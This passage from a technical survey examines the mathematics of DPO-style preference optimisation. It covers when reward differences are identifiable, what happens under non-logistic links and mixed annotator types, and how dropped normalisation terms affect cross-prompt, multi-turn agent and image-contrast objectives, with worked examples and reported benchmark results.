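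Their repair, AuxDPO, adds δ to the implicit rewards inside the DPO loss and trains it together with the policy, subject to this equation. In the two-prompt example, the equation requires the adjustments to the two long-minus-short differences to sum to zero, so they can be written as d and −d. A perfect fit then requires θ + d = 2 and θ − d = −1, which gives d = 1.5 and θ = 0.5. This value of θ is the same as RLHF's and no longer depends on the pair counts. The general theorem gives the same result approximately when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model.

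In practice, AuxDPO stores two auxiliary values for each preference pair and uses a penalty to enforce the equation approximately within each batch. This follows the theory only loosely. A large network can have far more parameters than the dataset has responses, and if the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the equation exactly. The implementation therefore includes a way to keep the auxiliary values from going to zero.

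Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and measuring its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs built from the exam's own questions, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one test of a smaller model. When they trained only a small part of the network, AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO, as the theory predicts. These tests measure accuracy, not the distance between the true reward and the surface, so they do not establish that a better-specified reward caused the gains.

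### Preferences that do not fit the logistic model

A larger network cannot make the Bradley–Terry model fit preferences that do not follow it. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in 80%. The order is consistent, but Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds of A beating C to equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C, which would make A beat C in 84.5% of comparisons.

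Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure by adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses:

f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A)

where f(A,B) is the log-odds that A beats B. In the example, the sum is 0.847 + 0.847 − 1.386 = 0.308. For reward differences under Bradley–Terry it is always zero, since each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Wills and colleagues square the sum and average it over prompts and random triples of responses. They call the result the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

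Their main approximation result bounds the excess loss, which is the gap between the lowest loss reward differences can achieve and the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. One upper bound has a part that depends on how well the network approximates scores, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and a part that depends on the triangle-curl, which does not shrink. Under additional boundedness assumptions, the excess loss is also at least a constant multiple of the triangle-curl, so neither more data nor a larger network can remove this loss.

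With equal numbers of each pair in the example, the best-fitting scores imply that A beats B in 68.1% of comparisons, B beats C in 68.1%, and A beats C in 81.9%. All three figures are slightly wrong, and different pair counts would spread the errors differently, but the excess loss is only about 0.001 per comparison. Wills and colleagues also show that the drop in accuracy in picking the more popular response is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, or about 4.5 percentage points here. The actual drop is zero because the fitted scores rank all three responses correctly.

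### An unknown link function

Preferences with a non-zero triangle-curl may still come from a single reward, because the judges may respond to reward differences through a function other than the logistic. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows for this by modelling the probability of preferring y₁ as Ψ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where the link function Ψ is unknown but non-decreasing and the same for every comparison.

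The scale of the rewards is again undetermined, because stretching Ψ can offset any change in scale. When every prompt has only two possible responses, any increasing odd transformation of the reward differences, not just a rescaling, fits equally well if Ψ changes to compensate.

Three responses to a prompt restrict these transformations. Let u be the reward difference between A and B, and v the difference between B and C, so that the difference between A and C is u + v. If a transformation m also produces valid reward differences, it must satisfy

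m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only non-decreasing solutions have the form m(u) = a·u with a ≥ 0. Kallus uses this argument to show that a sufficiently varied set of prompts and responses identifies the rewards up to one positive scale shared by all prompts and an offset for each prompt. All three pairs in each triangle must lie in the support of the data.

In the example with frequencies of 70%, 70% and 80%, if A–B and B–C have the same reward difference u, the A–C difference must be 2u, so the link function equals 0.7 at u and 0.8 at 2u. If a pair of responses to another prompt also splits 80 to 20, its reward difference is 2u. This comparison requires the prompts to share a link function, so it fails if judges choose more randomly on some topics than on others.

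The missing scale of the rewards matters when developers fix β, because doubling the rewards then changes the optimal policy. Kallus instead fixes a budget for the average KL divergence from the reference model. In the earlier example where A's reward is higher by ln 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.057. If the rewards doubled, a budget of 0.057 would require β = 2 and give the same policy. The data and the budget therefore identify the policy, even though the data do not identify the scale of the rewards.

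Kallus tests three ways of training without a known link function. One fits the link as a non-decreasing curve, another estimates it by smoothing the labels, and the third replaces DPO's comparison of two responses with a comparison of two preference pairs. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, all of them did well when the true link was logistic. DPO did worse as the link moved further from that form, and the smoothing method achieved the highest reward throughout.

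Kallus found a similar pattern in a small language-model experiment, which used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5,000 prompts and labels simulated from a separate reward model, with four repetitions. The method that compares pairs of pairs was the most stable of the three, although its training loss is still logistic and the exact theorem doesn't cover it. Kallus advises reading the result qualitatively. The experiment tests robustness to a known change in the link function and doesn't show which link human judges follow.

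If the link can differ between comparisons, and the only condition is that equal rewards give even odds, every reward that orders the responses the same way as the true reward fits the data. Kallus points out that this generally rules out identifying the sizes of reward differences in flexible model classes. The data can then identify the best response to a prompt but not the KL-penalised policy, as with noiseless labels.

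### Noise that varies between responses

A narrower way to relax the common link is to assume that judges perceive each response's quality with normally distributed noise, and that some responses produce more noise than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use the formula

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the mean rewards, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They prove that two changes leave every preference probability the same: adding a constant to all the means, and multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

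For instance, a mean difference of 1 with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 gives Φ(1), or 84%, and so does a mean difference of 2 with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6. Because the normalisation happens within each comparison, same-prompt data cannot determine the additive constant or the multiplier, which may both differ between prompts. A prompt with only one compared pair provides one frequency for four unknowns, the two means and the two standard deviations. The order of the means is still identifiable, because the response with the higher mean wins more than half the time.

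Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two labels for each single response, which they call anchors. The labels record whether its perceived quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that exceeds them with probabilities of 84.1% and 50% has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is r = 1 and its standard deviation is s = 2. If the first probability were 97.7%, z₁ would be 2, so r would still be 1 but s would fall to 1. One threshold would give only one equation for the two unknowns. Because all prompts share the thresholds, the anchors also determine the prompt-level offset, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot do.

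The proof requires the anchor labels and the preferences to come from the same perceived quality. In the experiments, Fang and colleagues obtained the anchor labels from an external reward model or from language-model judges, and set the thresholds at quantiles of these models' scores. The anchors therefore fix the scale of the human annotators' rewards only if the annotators agree with these models on what counts as good or bad.

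The anchors improved the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. Fang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per comparison. RewardBench accuracy was 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for a normal-noise model without anchors, and 80.4% for one with anchors from a DeepSeek model. On a second test, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. The anchors also weakened a strong correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations, as expected if they help separate the two. The accuracy gain is weaker evidence for identification than this change in correlation, because the anchored models also learned from a capable judge whose labels the baselines never received.

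*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale without claiming that it identifies noise, because disagreement can reflect an unclear task or legitimate differences in preference. Its analysis shows that variation in response length can change the fitted scale even when normalised reward differences and preference strength stay the same.

### Several types of annotator

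Differences between people cause a separate identification problem. Suppose half the users have rewards of ln 4, 0 and −ln 4 for responses A, B and C, and the other half have the reverse. The first group chooses A over B 80% of the time and the second group 20% of the time, so the pooled frequency is 50%. The pooled frequency is also 50% for the other two pairs. Users who were indifferent among all three responses would produce the same data.

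The two types' preferences cancel because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1. Whatever the size of d, binary choices therefore cannot distinguish a population split equally between two opposite types from one in which every user is indifferent. Rankings of three responses can distinguish them, because under the Plackett–Luce model both groups in the example place B second in 62% of their rankings, while indifferent users place it second in a third of theirs.

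*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) establishes the general result that binary comparisons cannot identify users' hidden preferences from finite data per user, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more responses are sufficient, even if incomplete. Binary comparisons can still reveal that users differ if the data show which user made each choice. In the example, someone who chooses A over B has a 68% chance of choosing B over C, compared with 50% for an indifferent user. But detecting such differences is easier than recovering the full mixture of preferences.

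Rankings still do not determine each annotator type's prompt-level offset, but they do contain information about how users differ. Chidambaram and colleagues use this information in a version of DPO that alternates between estimating annotator types and training a model for each type. They then combine the models into a single policy that limits the largest regret of any group.

Pooled binary data do not even determine which response has the higher average reward. Suppose that 60% of users prefer A to B by a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer B to A by a difference of 6. B's average reward is higher by 1.2, but A wins 53% of the comparisons. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.12 would produce the same frequency. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's policy in such cases follows the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they beat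 the alternatives. DPO therefore favours A here.

Users may split evenly because they have lasting differences in taste, or because they see no difference between the responses and the form doesn't allow a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies which combinations of these causes fit a given set of binary frequencies.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every preference pair satisfies

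log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / β

where y_w is the response that people tend to prefer. The condition fails when the reference model favours the other response so strongly that the KL-penalised optimum still gives that response at least as much probability. This can happen for reasons unrelated to quality, since a longer response usually has a lower total probability.

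RLHF and DPO can have the same optimum even when the condition fails. In an example with β = 1, two responses differ in reward by 1, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.047, which is a log-ratio of −3. The condition fails because −3 is less than −1. The RLHF optimum raises the log-ratio by 1 to −2, which gives the better response a probability of 0.119. For DPO, Bradley–Terry labels favour the better response σ(1), or 73.1%, of the time. The loss is therefore lowest when the implicit reward difference is 1, so the log-ratio is again −2.

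DPO and RLHF can also differ when the inequality holds. In the example with two prompts and one shared parameter, the reference model gives both responses in every pair equal probability, so the inequality always holds. Yet with equal numbers of pairs, DPO gives θ = 0.30 and RLHF gives θ = 0.5. For unlimited Bradley–Terry data, equivalence depends on whether the policy class can represent the reward and whether the comparisons connect the responses. The inequality indicates whether the shared optimum ranks the preferred response first, but it does not affect the identifiability of the reward difference.

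Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO's gradients become too weak to move the model past even odds. When every label favours the better response, the gradient's weight is ½ at the start of training, whatever the reference model's log-ratio. In the example, it would fall to 0.047 when the model reached even odds, so progress could be slow. With β = 0.1, it would fall only to 0.43. With Bradley–Terry labels, training stops at a log-ratio of −2 because that is the optimum, not because the gradient is too weak.

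Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin from the implicit reward difference inside the DPO loss, which forces the model to favour the preferred response more strongly. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 32.6% of comparisons after CPO and 28.9% after DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. However, the margin also changes the target for the implicit reward difference. In the example, even odds require a margin of 2, which makes the model's implicit reward difference 3, although the true difference is 1.

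## Algebra for related prompts: when normalisation terms cancel

So far, every comparison has been between two responses to the same prompt. Some training methods also compare a response to one prompt with a response to another, on the grounds that the prompts are related. The normalisation terms of the two prompts then do not necessarily cancel.

### Two responses to two prompts

Suppose a judge compares y₁, which answers prompt x₁, with y₂, which answers prompt x₂, and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

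P(y₁ under x₁ preferred to y₂ under x₂) = σ( r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂) )

Each true reward equals the implicit reward of the optimal policy, written r̂ here, plus the normalisation term for its own prompt. Substituting both gives

σ( r̂(x₁,y₁) − r̂(x₂,y₂) + β log( Z(x₁) / Z(x₂) ) )

The last term is zero only if the two partition functions are equal.

Same-prompt training data leave each prompt's offset undetermined, so they cannot supply the leftover term. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the DPO loss also does not train the model to preserve a good estimate of Z(x). A method that needs the term must learn or estimate it separately, as some methods for single-response feedback do.

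The leftover δ can change the result of training even if it does not depend on the policy. *TGDPO* (2025), which adds token-level rewards to DPO, includes a theorem that supports ignoring such a term. If φ depends on the policy and δ does not, then σ(φ + δ) has the same maxima and ascent directions as σ(φ), because the logistic function always increases. This is true for a single comparison with a single label, but a training loss averages over many. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ in 80% of comparisons. The loss is then lowest when φ + δ = ln 4. If δ is ln 4, the correct value of φ is zero, but training without δ would push φ to ln 4. The leftover also changes the size of each pair's gradient, so the direction of the average gradient can change when δ varies between pairs.

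### An example in which the order reverses

Let β = 1, and suppose that two prompts have the same two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5 under both prompts. The true rewards are ln 3 for A and ln 9 for B under x₁, and ln 2 for A and zero for B under x₂. The partition functions are

Z(x₁) = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6 and Z(x₂) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

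| Prompt | Response | True reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward | True minus implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | A | 1.099 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 1.792 |
| x₁ | B | 2.197 | 0.750 | 0.405 | 1.792 |
| x₂ | A | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| x₂ | B | 0 | 0.333 | −0.405 | 0.405 |

A's true reward is higher under x₁ than under x₂ by 0.405, but its implicit reward is lower by 0.981. The missing term is ln(6/1.5) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and adding it to −0.981 gives the correct 0.405. A Bradley–Terry judge would prefer A under x₁ to A under x₂ 60% of the time. Without this term, the formula gives 27%.

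In this example, the policy is optimal and every same-prompt reward difference is correct. A loses probability under x₁ because B is better, and gains it under x₂ because B is worse. The implicit reward measures how a response compares with those the reference model already produces for that prompt, so a mediocre answer to a prompt with poor alternatives can score higher than a good answer to a prompt with excellent ones.

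For some purposes that relative measure might be the right one. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) matches each preferred response in a training batch with every rejected response in the batch, including responses to other prompts, and always treats the preferred response as the winner, although no judge has made the cross-prompt comparisons. In the example, the method would count A under x₂ (preferred to B there) as better than A under x₁ (rejected in favour of B), which contradicts the true rewards but agrees with the implicit ones. With only two possible responses per prompt, such labels always agree with the implicit rewards of the optimal policy, because the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference model is one, so the better response has an implicit reward above zero and the worse one has an implicit reward below it. With more possible responses, both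 members of a pair may lie on the same side of zero, so the labels may disagree with the implicit rewards. One can therefore defend dropping the normalisation terms by reading the labels as judgements relative to each prompt, but the resulting scores then do not show which of two prompts received the answer with the higher true reward.

### What related prompts have to share

How large the leftover can be depends on two properties of the prompts. Suppose that, for every possible response, the reference probabilities under x₁ and x₂ differ by at most a factor of exp(δ), and the true rewards differ by at most ε. Each term in the sum Z(x₁) is then at most exp(δ + ε/β) times the matching term in Z(x₂), so the same holds for the sums. Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and repeating the argument with the prompts exchanged gives

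| β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) | ≤ ε + βδ

Paraphrases are the most favourable case. "How do vaccines work?" and "Explain how vaccines work" have much the same good and bad answers, so ε should be small. The value of δ is less certain because it depends on the probabilities of whole responses. If each token's probability differs by up to 2%, the probability of a 100-token response can differ by a factor of about 7, which makes δ about 2. At β = 0.1, that adds 0.2 to the bound.

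The leftover can matter even when its bound is small, because the reward difference under study may be just as small. Suppose that the reference model treats two paraphrases identically and that every response earns ε more under x₁. The normalisation terms then also differ by ε, and each response has the same implicit reward under both prompts. The true difference is ε and the measured difference is zero, so the error is as large as the quantity being measured, however similar the prompts are. In the example with A and B, δ is zero and ε is 2.197, from B's rewards. The leftover of 1.386 is within the bound but more than three times the difference in A's rewards.

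Dropping the term causes less error when the comparison is between a very good answer to one paraphrase and a very bad answer to another paraphrase. If the true rewards differ by 3 and the bound is 0.2, the predicted preference moves from 95.3% to 94.3% at worst. But the two answers would differ by nearly as much under a single prompt, and that comparison needs no approximation.

Prompts built from a common template can have very different answers. The correct answer to "What is 7 × 8?" is wrong for "What is 7,381 × 8,264?", so its reward and its reference probability both change sharply and the bound is useless. The partition functions may still be close, because Z depends only on how much reference probability lies on responses of each reward. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0, with β = 1. If the reference model answers the easy question correctly 90% of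 the time and the hard one 30% of the time, the partition functions are 2.55 and 1.52. The leftover is 0.52, about half the reward difference between a right and a wrong answer. If the model answered both questions correctly equally often, the leftover would be zero, even though their correct answers differ.

Yin and colleagues recognise that Z(x) reflects how well the reference model handles a prompt. They nevertheless omit it, on the assumption that prompts with similar meanings have similar partition functions, and they give less weight to pairs from dissimilar prompts. The weight multiplies the whole score, so with the normalisation terms included the score would be

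w · ( r̂(x₁,y₁) − r̂(x₂,y₂) + β log( Z(x₁) / Z(x₂) ) )

A smaller weight w reduces a pair's influence but doesn't change the ratio of the leftover normalisation term to the implicit reward difference. Unrelated prompts also retain a non-negligible influence. The weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the cosine distance between numerical representations of the two prompts. In the main paired setting, τ is 0.5 and each processor handles eight prompts. A prompt at distance 1 then receives 0.135 times the weight of an exact match. If all seven other prompts are at that distance, their combined weight is 0.95 times that of the exact match, so cross-prompt pairs receive nearly half of the total. Yin and colleagues' own correction also contains Z(x₁) − Z(x₂), whereas the derivation gives log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂). In the example, these differences are 4.5 and 1.386. They list the assumption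 of a constant Z(x) among the method's limitations.

Another case arises with image models, when the question stays the same but the image changes. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) consider training that prefers a description paired with its original image m to the same description paired with an altered image m′. They derive the leftover term β log( Z(m,x) / Z(m′,x) ) and argue that it cannot vanish because the reference model has different response distributions for the two images. But different distributions can have equal partition functions, as the arithmetic questions would if they were equally hard. The argument therefore shows only that the term need not vanish, which is enough to make omitting it unsafe.

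Deng and colleagues address this by showing the model both images at once, with an instruction specifying which one to describe. Both responses then have the same images and instruction as their prompt, so the normalisation term cancels exactly, as in an ordinary same-prompt comparison. Users normally supply a single image, however, so the method needs additional loss terms to transfer what the model learns to that setting.

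### Double differences inside one logistic function

A different arrangement removes both normalisation terms while keeping the prompts separate. The double difference is the reward difference between A and B under x₁ minus the same difference under x₂:

( r(x₁,A) − r(x₁,B) ) − ( r(x₂,A) − r(x₂,B) )

In the double difference, each prompt contributes one reward with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so its normalisation term cancels. In the example, the true rewards give (ln 3 − ln 9) − (ln 2 − 0) = −ln 6, or −1.792. The implicit rewards give (−0.693 − 0.405) − (0.288 + 0.405), which is also −1.792. The double difference is exact even though the comparison of A across prompts had the wrong sign.

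*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a method for following complex instructions, applies the Bradley–Terry model to such a double difference. It compares two groups, each containing both prompts with one response per prompt, and a group's reward is the sum of its two rewards. In the example, one group has A under x₁ and B under x₂, and the other swaps the responses. The first group wins with probability σ(−ln 6), or 1/7.

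All four rewards must be inside the same logistic function. One can split the double difference into two comparisons that each hold the response fixed and change the prompt:

( r(x₁,B) − r(x₂,B) ) + ( r(x₂,A) − r(x₁,A) )

Here the order of A and B is reversed, so the total is ln 6. If c stands for β log( Z(x₁) / Z(x₂) ), the B comparison leaves behind c and the A comparison leaves behind −c. They cancel when one adds the comparisons before applying the logistic function. If each comparison has its own loss, the total is instead

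−log σ( r̂(x₁,B) − r̂(x₂,B) + c ) − log σ( r̂(x₂,A) − r̂(x₁,A) − c )

and no algebra removes c from this sum. Deng and colleagues describe earlier image methods that add two losses of this form and omit the leftover from each.

Dropping c can severely distort the policy. In the example, a Bradley–Terry judge would choose B under x₁ over B under x₂ 90% of the time, and A under x₂ over A under x₁ 40% of the time. Suppose training uses equal numbers of these comparisons and drops c. Since the probabilities of A and B sum to one, a policy that makes B more likely under x₁ than under x₂ must make A less likely under x₁ than under x₂. The implicit reward differences, taken in the order of the comparisons above, therefore have the same sign, whereas the true ones are 2.197 and −0.405. The closest the policy can come is 2.197 and zero, which it approaches by giving A a probability near one under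 both prompts while keeping B nine times as likely under x₁ as under x₂. It then almost never chooses B under x₁, whereas the optimal policy would do so 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a version that needs less memory and keeps only half of their expression. With B as the preferred answer to x₁, the part that remains is

2 r̂(x₁,B) − r̂(x₁,A) − r̂(x₂,B)

Under x₁, two copies are positive and one is negative, so the corresponding true value is larger by β log( Z(x₁) / Z(x₂) ). In the example, the implicit rewards give ln 6.75 and the true rewards give ln 27. The normalisation terms therefore do not cancel exactly in the less demanding version.

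As well as the normalisation terms, a double difference removes any quantity g(y) added to a response's reward under both prompts. A judge's bonus of 0.01 per token would cancel, because each response appears once on each side of the comparison. Real merits that make a response better under both prompts, such as clear writing, would also cancel. Unlike a prompt-level offset, g(y) changes the optimal policy. The policy that gives A probabilities of 0.25 under x₁ and 0.667 under x₂ has the same double difference as one that gives A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.982.

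Double differences alone determine less than same-prompt comparisons do. Complete same-prompt comparisons also determine every double difference, because each is one identified reward difference minus another. Training on double differences might still help a model learn from limited data which details of a prompt matter, but only experiments can establish that.

### Several turns of one conversation

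An agent that shops on a website or carries out a simulated science experiment acts over several turns. At each turn it chooses an action based on a state, which contains the task, its earlier actions and the replies to them. Preference data for agents compare whole trajectories that start from the same task. Once the actions differ, the later states differ too, and each state acts as a prompt with its own partition function. The number of turns can also differ, as in the tool-use dialogues of *DiaTool-DPO* (2025).

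Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, conclude that the partition functions cannot cancel in the multi-turn setting under DPO's usual penalty. They apply the single-turn formula separately at every turn, which leaves a term β log Z(s) for each state. But if the optimal policy plans ahead and each action leads to a known next state, the reward for a turn equals its implicit reward plus V(s) − V(s′), where s′ is the next state and V is the soft value function introduced for partial texts. Summed over a trajectory, these differences telescope to V of the starting state. Both trajectories share that state, so V cancels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) likewise notes that DPO-style methods apply beyond single responses when transitions are deterministic.

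Randomness in the environment prevents the normalisation terms from cancelling. Suppose an agent has only one possible action, and the website then returns a reward of 2 or 0 at random. The trained policy must equal the reference model, so the two possible trajectories both have an implicit reward of 0, although their true rewards differ by 2.

Shi and colleagues' method, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), changes the penalty so that a single partition function covers all states. The new penalty compares how often two policies visit each combination of a state s and an action a. For trajectories of T turns, this occupancy measure is

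d(s,a) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ) · Σ_t γᵗ · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The turns run from t = 0 to T − 1, and the discount factor γ, between zero and one, gives later turns less weight. The fraction in front makes the total equal one. Maximising the reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures gives

d_opt(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) · exp( r(s,a)/β ) / Z

This is the usual formula with occupancy measures in place of policies. The occupancy measure is a single distribution over all states and actions, so Z sums over all of them and has the same value at every turn.

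Even a constant Z does not cancel when the trajectories differ in length, because every turn adds another discounted copy of β log Z. With γ = 0.9, a five-turn trajectory contains 4.10 copies and a ten-turn trajectory contains 6.51. Subtracting the longer from the shorter leaves −2.42 · β log Z. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's discounted reward by its discounted number of turns, which is (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) for a trajectory of T turns. Each trajectory then contains one copy of β log Z, and the two copies cancel.

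Length normalisation changes the assumption about the labels, because the Bradley–Terry model now applies to a trajectory's average reward per turn instead of its total. If two agents each earn a reward of 1 on their last turn, one after five turns and the other after ten, their discounted totals are 0.656 and 0.387, a ratio of 1.7. After length normalisation they are 0.160 and 0.059, a ratio of 2.7. Whether judges care that much about length is an empirical question.

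The remaining unknowns are the occupancy measures. Since a state contains the whole history, an agent can reach it in only one way, and its probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. The replies have the same probabilities under the trained policy and the reference model, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains at turn t is the product of the policy ratios for all actions up to that turn. An early action thus appears in the terms for all later turns as well, and its total weight is

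φ(t,T) = γᵗ · (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

The DMPO loss is the DPO loss with each action's log-ratio multiplied by a weight. With γ = 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. If γ is zero, only the first action counts and the loss is the same as for single-turn DPO.

The formula for the optimal occupancy measure can also give a result that no policy can produce. Consider tasks of two turns with β = 1 and γ close to one, in which every first action has a reward of zero and every last action has a reward of ln 3. The reference model spends half its turns on each, so Z is 2, and the formula assigns a quarter of all turns to first actions and three quarters to last ones. No policy can achieve this split, because every trajectory has one first action and one last action. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unreachable and describe their loss as a good approximation,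 exact in many cases. The problem matters for their own experiments, which also give the reward at the end of the task.

DMPO earned a higher average reward than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. The comparisons used two models with about 7 billion parameters and three text simulations: a shopping site, elementary science experiments and household tasks. The losing trajectories included repeated actions and meaningless words. On the shopping task, the Llama model scored 0.666 with DMPO and 0.641 with DPO, but on familiar household tasks it scored 0.433 with DMPO and 0.474 with DPO.

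In a separate test on the science tasks, Shi and colleagues sorted the losing trajectories by length into three groups with equal numbers of pairs. DPO's results fell quickly as the losing trajectories became longer, while DMPO's remained fairly stable. This is the expected result if length normalisation removes a real bias. But DMPO also gives later actions less weight, which by itself would limit the damage from long, repetitive trajectories, and a smaller γ worked best when the data were noisy. Separating the two effects would require a test that changed only the length normalisation.

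## Experiments with objectives that contrast related prompts

Language models that also take images as input tend to make too little use of them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, tested how well such a model predicted 1,000 captions when given a matching image, a similar image that contradicted the caption, or no image. On average, the model predicted the captions best with no image and worst with the matching one.

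Developers have tried to correct this with image contrasts, which keep the response fixed and change the image. For a question x, an original image m and an altered image m′, the leftover term from the previous section is

c = β log( Z(m,x) / Z(m′,x) )

### How a missing term changes the gradient

mDPO, a method from 2024, is typical. It adds two losses to the ordinary DPO loss. The first favours a response given the original image over the same response given a cropped copy. The second, called an "anchor", grows when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The image loss omits the prompt-dependent term c.

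Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, work out how dropping c affects training. If u is the implicit reward difference between the two images, the correct loss weights a pair's gradient by σ(−(u + c)), and the loss without c weights it by σ(−u). At the start of training u is zero, so the loss without c gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The correct weight would be 0.2 if c were ln 4, and 0.8 if c were −ln 4. Dropping c therefore changes the weight of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

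The previous section showed that a missing term also moves the optimum when judges disagree. In these datasets, however, the labels come from a rule that the matching image always wins. With such one-sided labels, the loss keeps falling as u grows, whatever c is, so the labels don't determine a finite c that a better loss could restore.

Liu and colleagues treat c as constant during training, whereas Deng and colleagues describe the partition function as dependent on the policy. The partition function is constant if the reward comes from a fixed judge. If the only reward available is the model's own implicit reward plus β log Z, substituting it into the definition of Z gives Z = Z, which is true for any value of Z. The policy and the reference model alone therefore cannot determine c.

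### Contradictory images and the symmetric loss

Wu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to reject a cropped or noisy image without relating its content to the text. Their method, S-VCO, uses pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as an object, a colour or a count. Each image has its own correct response. An "attend" loss trains the model to favour a response more with the matching image than with no image. A "reject" loss trains it to favour the same response less with the contradictory image than with no image. The method then swaps the images and applies both losses to the other response.

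The normalisation terms in S-VCO do not cancel. The attend loss omits β log( Z(m,x) / Z(x) ) and the reject loss omits β log( Z(x) / Z(m′,x) ), where Z(x) is the partition function without an image. These terms would cancel if all four comparisons shared one β and one logistic function, but S-VCO gives each comparison its own logistic function. Wu and colleagues present the losses without discussing these terms.

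They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on 11,000 image pairs and averaged the percentage improvement across a range of benchmarks. On LLaVA-1.5, S-VCO gained 12.2%, DPO 7.5% and mDPO 1.4%. On the newer LLaVA-Interleave, S-VCO gained 8.6%, and DPO and mDPO gained 4.7% each. The data mattered about as much as the loss. DPO lowered the LLaVA-Interleave average by 0.1% when trained on an older preference dataset, so the new image pairs improved DPO's result by nearly 5 points, and S-VCO's loss added about 4 more.

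Removing the swapped half of the loss reduced the gain on LLaVA-Interleave from 8.6% to 6.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on both correct image–response pairs lowered the average by 2.0%, so the contrast adds something beyond the correct examples. An objective can therefore drop the normalisation terms and still improve benchmark scores. Training DPO in both directions, with each image's own response preferred to the other image's, would test whether handling the terms correctly works better. This control uses the same images and responses, and its normalisation terms cancel, but Wu and colleagues do not include it in their main results.

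### Repairs that keep the image fixed

Liu and colleagues built their method, SymMPO, around this two-way loss in June 2025. The loss trains the model to prefer response y to y′ given image m, and y′ to y given image m′. Each comparison has a single image, so the normalisation terms cancel exactly.

SymMPO also includes an ordinary DPO loss, an anchor and a penalty on the difference between the two preference gaps. The normalisation terms cancel in the penalty too, but it makes an assumption about the rewards. The quantity that it squares is proportional to

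( r̂(m,y) − r̂(m,y′) ) + ( r̂(m′,y) − r̂(m′,y′) )

This is zero only if y and y′ are equally good on average over the two images. If y is better written, a judge comparing the two responses for the same image could identify its advantage, and the penalty would push the model away from it.

The anchor compares a single implicit reward with a constant, so there is no second normalisation term to cancel the first. It is a reasonable way to keep the preferred response probable, but the full SymMPO loss is not a pure Bradley–Terry likelihood.

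Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 models on 21,400 image–question pairs, with DPO and mDPO as baselines on the same data. They measured how accurately the models identified objects, attributes and relations in images, using the AMBER benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 71.3% after DPO, 80.6% after mDPO and 82.6% after SymMPO. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 69.2%, 83.8% and 84.9%. mDPO, which drops c, therefore achieved most of SymMPO's improvement over DPO.

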